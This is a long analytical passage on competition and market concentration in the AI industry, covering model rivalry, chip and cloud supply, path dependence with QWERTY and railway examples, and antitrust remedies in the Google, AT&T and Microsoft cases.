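OpenAI had released seven updates since the original GPT-4, which scored only 1,186. Its newest model would have beaten the original about 71% of the time, so a laboratory that had only just overtaken the original GPT-4 was still well behind the leaders. The 2023 lead had given way to a close contest among four companies, with a larger group some distance behind.

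First place on the leaderboard changed hands several times in 2024. Anthropic held it briefly in March, and Google took it in early August. Korinek and Vipra observe that OpenAI repeatedly released an update shortly after losing first place. OpenAI led in users and revenue throughout, so a company can evidently keep its customers long after losing its technical lead.

Developers still release new models in quick succession. Between 22 September and 28 October 2026, Anthropic released three models, OpenAI released one and Google announced two. Outsiders now have more difficulty comparing them. Google at first limited both of its models to cybersecurity specialists and partners, and Momentic found that no flagship model released in September or October came with scores on two widely used benchmarks, GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified. Public rankings also don't capture any lead a developer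 has from models it uses only internally.

Open-weight models limit what developers can charge for older capabilities. In November 2024, Meta's open Llama 3.1 scored 1,267 on a leaderboard based on users' everyday requests, which means people would have preferred its answers to those of OpenAI's best model about 40% of the time. It had overtaken the original GPT-4 within 20 months of that model's release. A developer that wants to charge more than the cost of running a model therefore has to offer a better model than those available for free. But open models may trail by more on difficult tasks such as long programming projects. Llama's licence also excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users, which prevented the largest social networks from using it to compete with Meta.

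### What falling prices show

Between March 2023 and November 2024, OpenAI cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92%. A million tokens of output from its GPT-4o model then cost $10. In October 2026, a million tokens cost $5 from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra and $0.50 from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, according to Momentic. Both models are two years newer than GPT-4o, though neither is its company's most capable.

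The price of an answer has probably fallen less than the price of a token. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* notes that reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying, tend to give longer responses. If the price per token halves but an answer uses four times as many tokens, the answer costs twice as much.

Falling prices also don't prove that a market is competitive. A monopolist cuts its price when its costs fall, because it can profit from the extra sales. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the monopolist passes on half of the saving. Assessing market power therefore requires comparing prices with costs.

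On that test, Anthropic's position has improved. In the first half of 2025 it spent about $2 on computing and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue, and a year later that had fallen to $0.55. After its other costs it still made an operating loss of 4% of revenue, or a profit of 10% by its own adjusted measure. A secure monopolist would normally earn much more. Low profits are weaker evidence about the future, because a company that expects to dominate the market might accept low profits for several years.

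### Chips and cloud computing

The market for the chips that developers use is far more concentrated. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from February 2024 that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the type of chip most developers use to train models. That share alone adds 9,604 points to the concentration index, which has a maximum of 10,000.

This estimate is old, and it overstates Nvidia's share of all AI chips because it leaves out processors that companies such as Google design for AI and use in their own data centres. Anthropic's spending gives a rough idea of how much that matters. Kahawatungu reports that Anthropic expects to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing power from SpaceXAI and Nvidia, and up to $114.5 billion with Google by 2033. Google also rents out Nvidia's chips, so the second sum may not all be spending on Google's designs, but a very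 large customer still has some choice of supplier.

The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the leading chips of both Nvidia and Google, so a developer that switches from one to the other still depends on TSMC. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, which gives that market a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 10,000, the maximum.

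Cloud computing has more suppliers. In 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found that Amazon and Microsoft each had between 30% and 40% of British spending on basic cloud infrastructure. Together, those shares would add between 1,800 and 3,200 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. General cloud spending is an imperfect guide to AI because a company with plenty of ordinary servers may lack enough of the processors needed to train a model.

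Developers can also get computing power from newer suppliers, but this doesn't necessarily make them less dependent on their competitors. Anthropic has contracts with the specialist firms Nscale and Lambda as well as with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It also rents computing power from SpaceXAI, which makes the rival Grok models.

### Ownership ties between the layers

Market shares don't show when one company owns part of another. In 2024, Korinek and Vipra listed nine AI companies that had large technology firms as investors. Nvidia had invested in six of them, including OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Microsoft had invested in three and had provided close to $14 billion to OpenAI alone.

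In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two American antitrust agencies, opened an inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Its staff reported in January 2025 that the cloud companies had received equity or a share of revenue for their money, along with rights to be consulted and some exclusive rights. The developers had agreed to spend a large part of the investment on their investors' cloud services.

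Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, which must spend $6 billion of it on that company's cloud. The investor gets $6 billion back as sales, before the cost of providing the service, and its share of the cloud market rises. A rival cloud company might be unable to win that work even by offering a better price. FTC staff warned that such terms could make it harder for developers to change suppliers and could give the cloud companies sensitive information about the developers' technology and business. They did not conclude that the partnerships broke the law.

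Ownership can also weaken competition without any restrictive terms. Suppose a cloud company owns 10% of a developer and also rents it computing power. If the cloud company's own model wins a customer from the developer, and that customer is worth $100 in profit to either company, the cloud company gains $100 but loses $10 through its stake. It may also lose $20 that it earned by renting the developer computing power to serve that customer. Its net gain would then be $70, so it has less reason to compete for the customer than an unconnected rival would.

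Some deals have much the same effect as a merger but do not appear in lists of acquisitions. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the developer Inflection AI and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Amazon and Google made similar deals with the start-ups Adept and Character.ai. OpenAI required investors in its October 2024 funding round to agree not to invest in its rivals, which made it harder for those rivals to raise money.

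Owning a stake in an AI company does not necessarily bring control of it. According to Kahawatungu, Anthropic's seven founders will together hold 50.1% of the votes after the company goes public, so Amazon and Google could not outvote them. Anthropic also had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, so it depends less on its investors for money. It still depends on them for data centres, since this covers only about a sixth of the roughly $800 billion in computing commitments that Mowshowitz reports.

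The evidence fits a market in which a few companies compete at the model layer and the supply of advanced chips is much more concentrated. Competition among model companies can change quickly, as it did in 2023 and 2024, but chip supply changes slowly because a new plant takes years to build and only one company supplies the machines it needs. A price war between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could therefore benefit their customers while leaving all three dependent on the same manufacturers.

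## Path dependence and the meaning of an irreversible lead

The third premise of the argument is that nobody can undo a tipped market at acceptable cost. Economists have debated a more general form of this claim, known as path dependence, since the 1980s.

### What path dependence does and does not imply

A process is path-dependent if its outcome depends on the order of past events, not only on present costs and preferences. *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* (David, 2000) gives an exact definition from probability theory, in which a process is path-dependent if early events change the odds of its long-run outcomes. Arthur's model of two competing technologies meets this definition because technology A has a 50% chance of winning from an even start and a 75% chance with a lead of 7, although tastes and technologies are identical in both cases.

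A path-dependent process can become locked in, which David defines as entering a region around a stable outcome that the process can leave only if something outside it intervenes. In Arthur's example, history matters from the first purchase, but lock-in starts only when one technology is 14 adopters ahead. Lock-in need not be permanent. Swedish drivers, who could not safely have switched sides individually, kept to the left until September 1967, when the government moved all traffic to the right on a single day.

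Something may persist because it is still the best choice or because someone has already paid for it. Suppose an old machine makes a part for $8, while a new one would make it for $5 plus $4 to recover its purchase price. The owner will keep the old machine until it wears out. The economic historian Douglas Puffert considers this the most trivial form of path dependence because it lasts only as long as the machine.

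An outcome is inefficient if a feasible alternative would have left people better off in total. Keeping to one side of the road is path-dependent, locked in and persistent, but it isn't inefficient.

### Three degrees of path dependence

*Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1995) sorts path dependence into three degrees by the harm it does, and illustrates them with the contest between the VHS and Betamax video formats. If the two formats were equally good and VHS won by chance, the path dependence would be first-degree, which is harmless. If Betamax later proved better, but nobody could have known this when buyers chose VHS, it would be second-degree, which is regrettable. It would be third-degree, an avoidable mistake, if someone knew or could have found out that Betamax was better and a feasible arrangement would have secured it, but VHS still won.

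Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the first two degrees are common, but they think the third is rare, because anyone who sees such a mistake coming can profit by preventing it. They test this on an example of Arthur's in which all buyers have the same tastes and technology B improves faster than A:

| Earlier adopters | 0 | 20 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 12 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
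| Payoff from B | 4 | 10 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

If buyers look only at today's payoff, the first one takes A, the second has even more reason to do so, and nobody buys B. But a company that owned B could pay the first buyer 6 to choose it, the second 5.7, and so on until the payments reached zero after twenty buyers, at a total cost of 63. If A still had no users and offered a payoff of 10, the company could then charge the next eighty buyers up to 948 in all. A's owner could respond with its own subsidies, but B creates more value for a large market, so its owner can afford to spend more.

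This is a good answer to the fear that markets will choose bad technology, but it doesn't help much with the fear of concentrated power. The market avoids the inferior technology because one company owns the superior one and expects to charge for it later. Puffert points out that the three degrees don't account for who wins and who loses. If two AI developers had equally good models and luck gave one of them the whole market, Liebowitz and Margolis would classify the case as first-degree, even if the winner became more powerful than most governments.

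David also objects that the third degree comes close to contradicting itself. If everyone would gain from a change even after paying all the costs of organising it, rational people would already have made it. Few cases can pass such a test, so unsurprisingly Liebowitz and Margolis found none. He adds that the costs of switching count as losses too, because a different choice at the start might have avoided them. A customer who pays $5 million to switch to a supplier worth $6 million more gains $1 million, but would have saved $5 million by choosing that supplier first.

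### The QWERTY dispute

The typewriter keyboard became the standard test case for path dependence after *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) used it to introduce the idea to a wide audience of economists. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the letters of his early typewriter because its typebars, the metal arms that carried the letters, kept jamming. Remington took over manufacture in 1873. By the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rivals were selling typewriters with more sensible keyboards and no typebars.

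In David's account, touch typing decided the contest. It appeared late in the 1880s, and its teachers adapted it to Remington's QWERTY keyboard from the start. Employers then bought machines that trained typists could use, and new typists learned the keyboard that employers owned. Manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, but typists could not easily change their habits, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of other machines began to offer QWERTY. David concluded that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system". As evidence, he cited wartime US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on August Dvorak's 1932 keyboard paid for itself within ten days.

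Liebowitz and Margolis replied in 1990. According to Puffert, they showed that the experiments behind the most dramatic claims were dubious, and they cited ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2% to 6% at most. The political stakes were clear by 1996, when *Typing Errors*, a version of their critique in the magazine *Reason*, presented strong lock-in as the form of the theory that implied markets could not be trusted.

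Later research has further weakened the case against QWERTY. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, report that Dvorak conducted and wrote up the Navy study himself. A controlled test of 20 typists for the US government in 1956 found that those using his keyboard were less accurate. Galbraith and Kay also report that QWERTY suited the first machines well, because typebars jammed most easily when they were neighbours. In Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, a book of 145,000 words, pairs of letters with neighbouring typebars occur only 146 times on the QWERTY machine, compared with 2,358 times if the same machine had used Dvorak's layout.

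The ability to rearrange a computer keyboard with software does not rule out path dependence as the reason QWERTY survives. Galbraith and Kay conclude that it does, since hardly anyone makes the change. But although software saves typists from buying a new keyboard, they must still relearn how to type, and a Dvorak typist still finds QWERTY on other people's computers. The jamming evidence fits path dependence rather well, because typebars explain why Sholes chose the layout but not why people with touchscreens use it. Galbraith and Kay do find that QWERTY makes good use of alternating hands, but they tested only ten common letter pairs and five common triples.

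The size of QWERTY's disadvantage remains in dispute. Puffert cites the ergonomics expert Donald Norman's estimate that it is about 10% less efficient than the alternatives. Even a real disadvantage may not justify switching. If another keyboard were 5% faster, someone who typed for two hours a day would save about six minutes a day. If relearning took 100 hours, recovering that time would take more than four working years. The evidence supports David's claim that history shaped the keyboard, but not the claim that the market failed to capture a large and easy gain.

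### Railway gauges and coal wagons

Railways are a better-documented example because engineers recorded what they preferred and why they didn't get it. More than half the world's railways have rails 4 feet 8.5 inches apart. According to Puffert, the engineer George Stephenson knew this gauge from horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle and used it for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became a model for others. His rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Most engineers have since preferred a wider gauge than Stephenson's, but a new line gains so much from running trains onto its neighbours' track that it nearly always adopts their gauge.

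The choice of railway track width mattered less than the failure to agree on one. Builders of early local lines did not expect them to join up, and by the 1870s North America had six gauges in wide use. The continent converged on a common gauge quickly once long-distance traffic grew. Spain has not converted because of the estimated $5 billion cost, even though keeping a different gauge has become more expensive as trade with the rest of Europe has grown. Conversion was hardest where a network had grown large before anyone could see the value of a common standard. Puffert attributes the waste mainly to this lack of foresight, which makes it a case of second-degree path dependence.

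The small coal wagons that British railways used until the mid-twentieth century may be an example of the third degree. Puffert cites research by Peter Scott, who calculated that larger, modern wagons would have cut railway operating costs by about 56% and earned society a return of about 24%. But the mines owned many of the wagons, regulations protected the mines' rights, and a railway would save little until most of the old wagons had gone. Private bargaining did not end this lock-in, but the wagons soon disappeared after the government nationalised both the mines and the railways. Scott did not estimate whether the gains justified the cost of such a large reform.

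### What delay costs

Arthur's two-technology model, with its preference gap of 4 and gain of 0.3 per adopter, can show how the cost of undoing a lead rises with time. Once A is ahead, a buyer who prefers B will return to it only if she receives a subsidy of at least

0.3 × lead − 4

This figure is 0.2 at a lead of 14, when the market has just locked in, and 26 at a lead of 100. Moving from the first lead to the second takes only 86 more sales, because every buyer now chooses A.

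To restore competition, a government would have to keep paying buyers to choose B until it drew level with A, including those who prefer A, who each need 0.3 × lead + 4. Half of all buyers prefer A, and each sale of B reduces the lead by one. The last column gives the expected total of these payments.

| A's lead | Subsidy to a buyer who prefers B | Expected total to bring B level |
|---|---|---|
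| 14 | 0.2 | 44 |
| 50 | 11 | 395 |
| 100 | 26 | 1,527 |

The total rises almost 35-fold from the first row to the last, while the lead grows only about sevenfold. For AI, the equivalent policy might be paying hospitals to use the second-best model while its developer catches up. Arthur warns that such a policy is also hard to control, because a subsidy large enough to work can drive out the former leader. He thinks a government that clearly prefers one outcome should tilt the market at the beginning.

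These figures apply to a technology that keeps improving with every sale. If improvement stopped after 20 adopters, A's popularity would be worth at most 6, and a subsidy of 2 would always win back a buyer who preferred B. The cost of delay therefore depends on whether the leader's advantage is still growing, which market shares at a single point in time can't show.

### Leads that ended and leads that lasted

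Large leads in information technology have often ended, though many of them lasted for more than ten years.

| Leader | Approximate length of lead | Main reason it ended |
|---|---|---|
| IBM in computing | 1950s to 1980s | New technology |
| Nokia in mobile phones | 1998 to 2012 | New technology |
| Myspace in social networks | 2005 to 2008 | Direct rivalry |
| Internet Explorer in web browsers | Late 1990s to 2012 | Direct rivalry, perhaps with help from the law |
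| Windows on desktop computers | Since the early 1990s | It continues |
| Google in web search | Since the early 2000s | It continues |

IBM never lost the market for mainframes, the large computers on which it had built its position, but businesses began to buy smaller machines instead. When IBM launched its own personal computer in 1981, Microsoft supplied the operating system and Intel the processor, and both companies could sell the same products to IBM's imitators. The American government had sued IBM for monopolisation in 1969 and dropped the case in 1982. During those years IBM started to sell software separately from its computers, which helped independent software companies, but it is hard to say how much the lawsuit had to do with this. The law had less to do with Nokia's fall. Nokia was good at making reliable phones with keypads, but after Apple's iPhone appeared in 2007, buyers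 wanted touchscreens and a wide choice of apps.

Myspace lost to Facebook, a product of the same kind. Myspace users could open a Facebook account without closing their old one, so they did not have to persuade all their friends to move at once. Internet Explorer had more than 90% of the browser market in the early 2000s, but Microsoft released no major new version between 2001 and 2006, and its users moved first to Firefox and then to Google's Chrome. Antitrust cases in America and Europe restricted how Microsoft could promote its browser. Chrome was also fast and free, and Google could advertise it on the world's most popular website.

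Sony lost an early lead faster than any of these companies. According to Liebowitz and Margolis, its Betamax had the American market for home video recorders almost to itself for nearly two years. In the summer of 1977 RCA began to sell a VHS machine that could record for four hours, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax. Few households owned a recorder of either kind at the time, and the longer recording time mattered more to buyers than Sony's head start.

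Windows and Google have lasted because each had advantages that reinforced one another, and no rival product was good enough to overcome them. Companies write desktop software for Windows because most desktop computers run it. Google has a long record of searches and pays other companies to make it the default search engine on their devices. But Windows' lead now matters less, because people do much of their computing on phones, where Microsoft failed. A company can keep its market but lose much of its power if customers stop depending on that market.

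In these cases, new technology and direct rivals ended more leads than the law did by itself. The two can work together. In David's account, microwave transmission undermined the regulated position of the American telephone monopoly AT&T from the 1950s, and its break-up followed. These examples are all famous, so they can't show how often dominant firms fall. David also warns against treating an eventual fall as proof that no lock-in existed. Nokia's 14 years in first place would count as temporary in a history of technology, but a company with a comparable lead in very capable AI could use those years to secure power that outlasted its market share.

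### Whether AI would unseat its own leaders

If new technology usually ends long leads, whether today's leaders keep their position depends largely on whether AI will be that technology or will help them adapt to it. Search offers some early evidence. ChatGPT, released in 2022 by a company far smaller than Google, threatened Google much as the iPhone had threatened Nokia. Google responded with AI-written summaries in its search results and with Gemini, which became the second most visited assistant. Most of Google's existing resources, including its data centres, its researchers and the Android operating system, were still useful for the new product, unlike much of Nokia's software after the iPhone arrived.

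Incumbents also have a financial reason to hesitate before replacing their own products. Suppose a leader earns $100 million a year from an old product and could earn $120 million from a new one that would replace it. The leader gains only $20 million by launching it, while a newcomer would gain the full $120 million. Economists call this the replacement effect. It disappears if the leader is sure that someone else will launch the product, because the leader is then choosing between earning $120 million and earning nothing.

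The most dangerous invention for a frontier developer might be a way to train good models with very few chips. Anthropic, for instance, would still owe many of the payments it has promised for computing power, even if newcomers no longer needed as much. But a developer whose AI did most of its research might discover the method first, or reproduce a rival's version within weeks. Past incumbents often failed because they lacked the right engineers or took years to retrain the ones they had. A company whose research was done by AI it could copy at will would have neither problem.

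At present, the older pattern of leaders losing their position looks more relevant. People still direct the research, methods leak to competitors, and rivals have repeatedly caught up with the best public models. That pattern would be much less relevant if one company fully automated its research, kept the result private and had enough chips to use it.

### Acting early or late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the problem this creates for governments. While a technology is new, they could change its course cheaply but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people and businesses depend on it that change is slow and expensive. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma, and Spain's railways are an example.

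A simple calculation shows when it pays to act before the facts are known. Suppose that early action costs society 10 and reliably prevents tipping, while correcting a tipped market later costs 200. If p is the chance that the market would otherwise tip, acting early is cheaper on average when

200 × p > 10

that is, when p is more than 5%. A government could then think tipping unlikely and still be right to act. If early action worked only half the time, the threshold would be 10%.

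Frank Easterbrook, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, made the classic argument for more caution in *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984). He argued that when a court wrongly leaves a monopoly alone, the monopoly's high prices attract competitors, who eventually correct the mistake. But a ruling that wrongly forbids a useful practice binds other firms too, and no competitor can undo it, so intervention can also cause lasting harm.

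To include that harm, suppose that acting in a market that would not have tipped costs a further 40, for instance because the rules discourage investment. Acting early now pays only if

200 × p > 10 + 40 × (1 − p)

which raises the threshold to about 21%. The other half of Easterbrook's argument raises it again. If half of all tipped markets reopened by themselves after doing 40 of damage, the average cost of waiting for a market to tip would be 120 instead of 200, and the threshold would be about 31%.

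All these costs are invented, and a different view of AI would change them greatly. If a tipped AI market could cause damage of 2,000 instead of 200, the threshold would fall to about 2.5%, even with the cost of mistaken intervention included. People who agree about the chance of tipping may therefore disagree about policy if they disagree about how reversible the result would be.

David proposes a way to avoid some of the choice. Instead of picking winners, governments would try to keep the market from locking in until people know more about the alternatives. Suppose keeping a market open for a year costs 4, and by the end of the year the government knows whether the market will tip. It then spends 10 on prevention only if needed. With a 20% chance of tipping and the original late cost of 200, this costs 6 on average, compared with 42 for acting immediately and 40 for doing nothing. The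 advantage disappears if the market locks in during the year or if the government learns nothing from waiting.

The US government followed a similar course with typewriters. In 1954 it was considering Dvorak's keyboard for all federal employees, but according to Galbraith and Kay it dropped the idea because of the test of 20 typists. Regulators would find it harder to test AI this way because developers keep some of their best models and much of the evidence about their research private. Waiting a year would be more useful if developers had to disclose both to regulators.

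## What law can correct before and after one firm dominates

American law allows a company to have a monopoly but forbids it to gain or keep one by excluding rivals. In a 1966 decision, the Supreme Court contrasted such exclusion with growth through a "superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". A firm that won its market through early luck, as in Arthur's model, would therefore have broken no law. Google, AT&T and Microsoft ended up in court because the government also accused them of excluding rivals.

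### The search case against Google

The Department of Justice and 11 states sued Google in October 2020. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in web search, and he decided on remedies in September 2025. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) explains that Google had paid phone makers, mobile carriers and browser developers to make it their default search engine, under contracts that were in effect exclusive. It paid them more than $26 billion in 2021. Half of all American searches went through these defaults, so rivals lacked the data they needed to improve. Google's market share rose from 80% in 2009 to 89.2% in 2020.

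| Remedy the government sought | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on exclusive contracts | Ordered, and extended to Google's AI products | Lets phone makers and browsers carry rivals |
| Sharing of search data with rivals | Ordered in a narrower form | Google's advantage in data came partly from illegal contracts |
| Supply of search results and ads to rivals | Ordered, largely on commercial terms | Helps rivals while they build their own technology |
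| Ban on payments for default placement | Refused for now | Could harm phone makers, browsers and their users |
| Sale of the Chrome browser | Refused | Weak causal link and technical disruption |
| Sale of Android if other remedies failed | Refused | No evidence that a sale was feasible |
| Choice screens for users | Refused | No proof that they increase competition in search |

The government wanted Google to sell Chrome because about 20% of American searches come through the browser's default setting. An appeals court ruled in the Microsoft case that before breaking up a company, a judge must find a significant causal connection between its illegal conduct and its monopoly. Judge Mehta couldn't find one, because Google also had the best search engine and had invested heavily in it. He also doubted that Chrome would work well without Google's infrastructure.

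The ban on payments was a harder decision. Mehta accepted that a ban could open the market to competition, but Google was still the best search engine, so Apple might keep it as the default without being paid. Google would then save the roughly $20 billion a year it had been paying Apple. Mozilla, which depends on Google's payments, feared that losing them could put its Firefox browser out of business. Google's monopoly had lasted so long that some of the companies best placed to help its rivals now needed its money. Mehta decided against a ban but said he would reconsider if competition did not recover.

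Generative AI led Mehta to broaden his order in some respects and be more cautious in others. At the original trial in 2023, no witness described AI chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the 2025 remedies hearing did. Mehta therefore barred exclusive contracts for Google's Gemini app and allowed AI developers to qualify for Google's search data. But he also cited heavy investment in AI as a reason to let Google keep paying for default placement, since well-funded rivals might now be able to compete for it.

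The evidence for that hope was mixed. An Apple executive testified that Google searches in the Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots. But Google's AI-written summaries had increased its American searches by 1.5% to 2%, and no rival had taken market share from it. Mehta acknowledged that judges are not especially good at predicting the future.

Mehta settled the precise terms in a second *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) that December, and both sides appealed. Google disputes the finding that it broke the law and the order to share data. The government wants the appeals court to reverse the decision on payments (MediaPost 2026, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*). In October 2026 they jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December (Koenig 2026, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). The data-sharing system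 was still not ready at the end of that month, and Mehta complained in court about the delay (Koenig 2026, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*).

### The advertising-technology case

A second case concerns the software that sells advertising space on websites. When someone opens a page, the publisher's ad server offers the space, an exchange collects bids from advertisers, and the server picks a winner. Google owns both the leading ad server, DFP, and the leading exchange, AdX. The government sued in January 2023, and in April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolised both markets, mainly by tying the two products together.

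On 2 September 2026, Brinkema declined to make Google sell AdX. National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case* reports that she instead ordered Google to end the tie, send AdX's bids to rival ad servers on the same terms as to its own, and let publishers take their data elsewhere. A monitor with access to Google's source code will check compliance for six years. An expert for the government estimated that ending just one of the forbidden pricing rules would cut AdX's commission from 20% to about 16.6%.

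Brinkema called a break-up "neither realistic nor needed". Like Mehta, she found the causal link between the illegal conduct and the monopoly too weak to justify one, although she thought the question was closer because Google had illegally acquired its monopolies as well as illegally maintained them. The government had found no buyer for AdX. Comparable migrations had taken five to eight years, while Google could carry out the behavioural remedies within 15 months. Digiday's *Why Google’s ad business escaped a breakup* adds that years of appeals would almost certainly have delayed a forced sale.

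The Department of Justice (2026) nevertheless called the ruling a significant victory, partly because Brinkema accepted that remedies should aim to end a monopoly, not just stop the illegal conduct. Montoya (2026) is more critical in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*. She argues that Google had repeatedly replaced one unfair practice with another, yet Brinkema struck out almost all the protections against retaliation. Brinkema also counted AI as a possible threat to the advertising market, but Montoya thinks such predictions have held up poorly in search, where Google has used Gemini to strengthen its position.

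Brinkema's timetable is a strong argument for behavioural remedies, but it depends on Google complying. If carrying out the remedies takes 15 months, rivals will have less than five of the six years to grow. The final judgment was still unfinished in mid-November, according to Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*.

### AT&T and Microsoft

Google's two cases took a fairly typical amount of time by the standards of large monopoly cases.

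| Case | Complaint | Remedy | Break-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 1974 | 1982 | Agreed in a settlement, carried out in 1984 |
| Microsoft | 1998 | 2002 | Ordered in 2000, overturned in 2001 |
| Google search | 2020 | 2025 | Refused |
| Google advertising | 2023 | 2026 | Refused |

Even the fastest took about three and a half years. If an AI developer's efficiency doubled every four months, it would double ten times in that period, an improvement of about a thousandfold.

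AT&T owned most of America's local telephone networks, and long-distance rivals such as MCI could not reach customers without them. An antitrust settlement made AT&T give up its local companies, which then had to connect all long-distance carriers on equal terms. According to the Federal Communications Commission, AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% in 1984 to about 55% in 1994. The break-up plausibly caused much of that fall, because the new local companies gained nothing by obstructing AT&T's rivals. But competition had already begun, and cheaper transmission technology would have helped newcomers anyway.

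Watzinger and Schnitzer estimate in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* that patenting by American inventors rose by 19% after the breakup, driven by companies outside AT&T's group.

Under a 1956 antitrust settlement, AT&T had to license its existing patents free of charge but kept its telephone monopoly. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler, Nagler and Schnitzer, 2020) found that other companies then built more on AT&T's inventions in other industries, but not in telecommunications, where AT&T could still shut out its rivals.

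The evidence from Microsoft is weaker. Its settlement required the company to disclose technical information so that other companies' software could work with Windows, and barred it from punishing computer makers for promoting rival products. Windows kept more than 90% of the desktop market for years afterwards. Supporters of the case argue that it stopped Microsoft from using Internet Explorer to steer people away from Google, which was then a small company. That is plausible, but nobody can observe what Microsoft would have done without the lawsuit, and there is no similar market without the remedy to use as a comparison.

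AT&T was easier to divide than Google would be because its local companies already existed as separate businesses, each with its own territory, while Chrome and AdX are deeply embedded in Google's systems. A frontier developer might be easier to divide in one respect, since a court could give each successor a complete copy of its best model. But the successors would have to split the staff and chips, and each would have to pay to train its next model. If the market were a natural monopoly, only one of them might survive.

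### Whether remedies move users

*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo, Gentzkow, Musolff and Salz, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,354 desktop users that tested why people stay with Google. Requiring Google users to choose a search engine raised the market share of Microsoft's Bing by only 1.1 percentage points. The researchers paid another group to use Bing for two weeks, and 33% then chose to keep it. They changed the default to Bing for a further group, and many of those users never changed it back.

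These results suggest that switching is easy but many people underestimate Bing or don't pay attention to which search engine they use. Defaults can therefore move market share without making users better off. Allcott and colleagues estimated that making Bing the default on desktop browsers would greatly reduce Google's share but leave many users with a search engine they liked less. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted this estimate when it refused the payment ban.

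They also estimated that giving Bing access to Google's data would raise the proportion of Bing searches in which the user clicked on a result from 23.5% to 24.8%, and Bing's market share by only about one percentage point. Mehta pointed out that this applied to desktop computers, where Bing was already good. The same data might help Bing more on phones, where it had 1.3% of searches and Google had 94.9%.

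Studies of choice screens in Europe have also found mostly small effects. After the European Commission fined Google over Android in 2018, Google began showing buyers of new Android phones a list of search engines to choose from. In *Competition and Defaults in Online Search*, Decarolis, Li and Paternollo compared Google's search share in Europe with its share where no such change had occurred. Google's share fell by less than one percentage point in Europe but by more than ten in Russia, where a similar remedy helped Yandex, a strong local rival. Choice screens seem to work best when people already know and like one of the alternatives.

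From 2010 Microsoft had to show European Windows users a screen offering a choice of browsers, but an update mistakenly removed it for about 15 million of them between May 2011 and July 2012. Mozilla reported that daily downloads of Firefox through the screen fell to about 20,000 and recovered to about 50,000 after Microsoft restored it. The screen evidently brought Firefox some users, although Mozilla was an interested party and some people who downloaded Firefox may not have kept using it.

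| Remedy in search | Estimated effect on market share |
|---|---|
| Required choice on desktop | Bing gains 1.1 points |
| Data sharing with Bing on desktop | Bing gains about 1 point |
| European choice screen on Android | Google loses less than 1 point |
| Russian remedy on Android | Google loses more than 10 points |
| Sale of Chrome | Google loses 7%, according to the government's expert |
| Ban on default payments | Google loses up to 31%, according to the same expert |

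The last two figures are forecasts, and Mehta found the 31% figure too speculative. For AI assistants, the result of the two-week trial may be the most useful. Two weeks is long enough for a user to judge a chatbot, but probably too short for a new personal agent to catch up with an established one.

### Rules that apply before a market tips

Germany has a rule against conduct that risks tipping a market. Section 20(3a) of its competition act, in force since January 2021, applies to companies with superior market power in markets with platforms or networks, even if they are not dominant. Such a company breaks the rule if it hinders competitors from building their own network effects and thereby creates a serious risk of significantly restricting competition on the merits. The obvious targets are penalties for users who also use a competing service, a practice known as multi-homing.

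The Regional Court of Berlin applied the rule in 2021 to ImmoScout24, a property website that gave estate agents discounts for listing homes there before they appeared on rival sites. Such a head start could draw house hunters to the larger site, which would in turn attract more estate agents. Few cases have followed, so there is little evidence that the rule has kept any market open.

The rule would also be awkward to apply to AI because it concerns network effects, which are weak for foundation models. It would not cover a developer that pulled ahead because of training costs or automated research. It would be more useful if shopping agents became marketplaces and the leading agent penalised sellers for offering lower prices through other agents.

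The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets rules in advance for "gatekeepers", very large companies that control important digital services. A company normally qualifies if it is worth at least €75 billion or has European turnover of at least €7.5 billion, and if one of its services has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. Gatekeepers must let users move their data, may not favour their own products in rankings, and must give rivals access to certain functions. The Commission can enforce these duties without proving that a gatekeeper has harmed competition.

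The DMA has no separate category for generative AI, but the Commission can reach an AI product through a service the Act lists, such as a search engine, an operating system or a virtual assistant. In January 2026 it opened proceedings to specify how Google must give rival AI services access to Android features that Gemini uses, and whether chatbot developers can receive Google's search data. In June it reached a preliminary view that the Act should cover two cloud services even though they fell below the usual thresholds, according to Mayer Brown's *What's Happening In Digital Markets Competition Regulation?* (2026).

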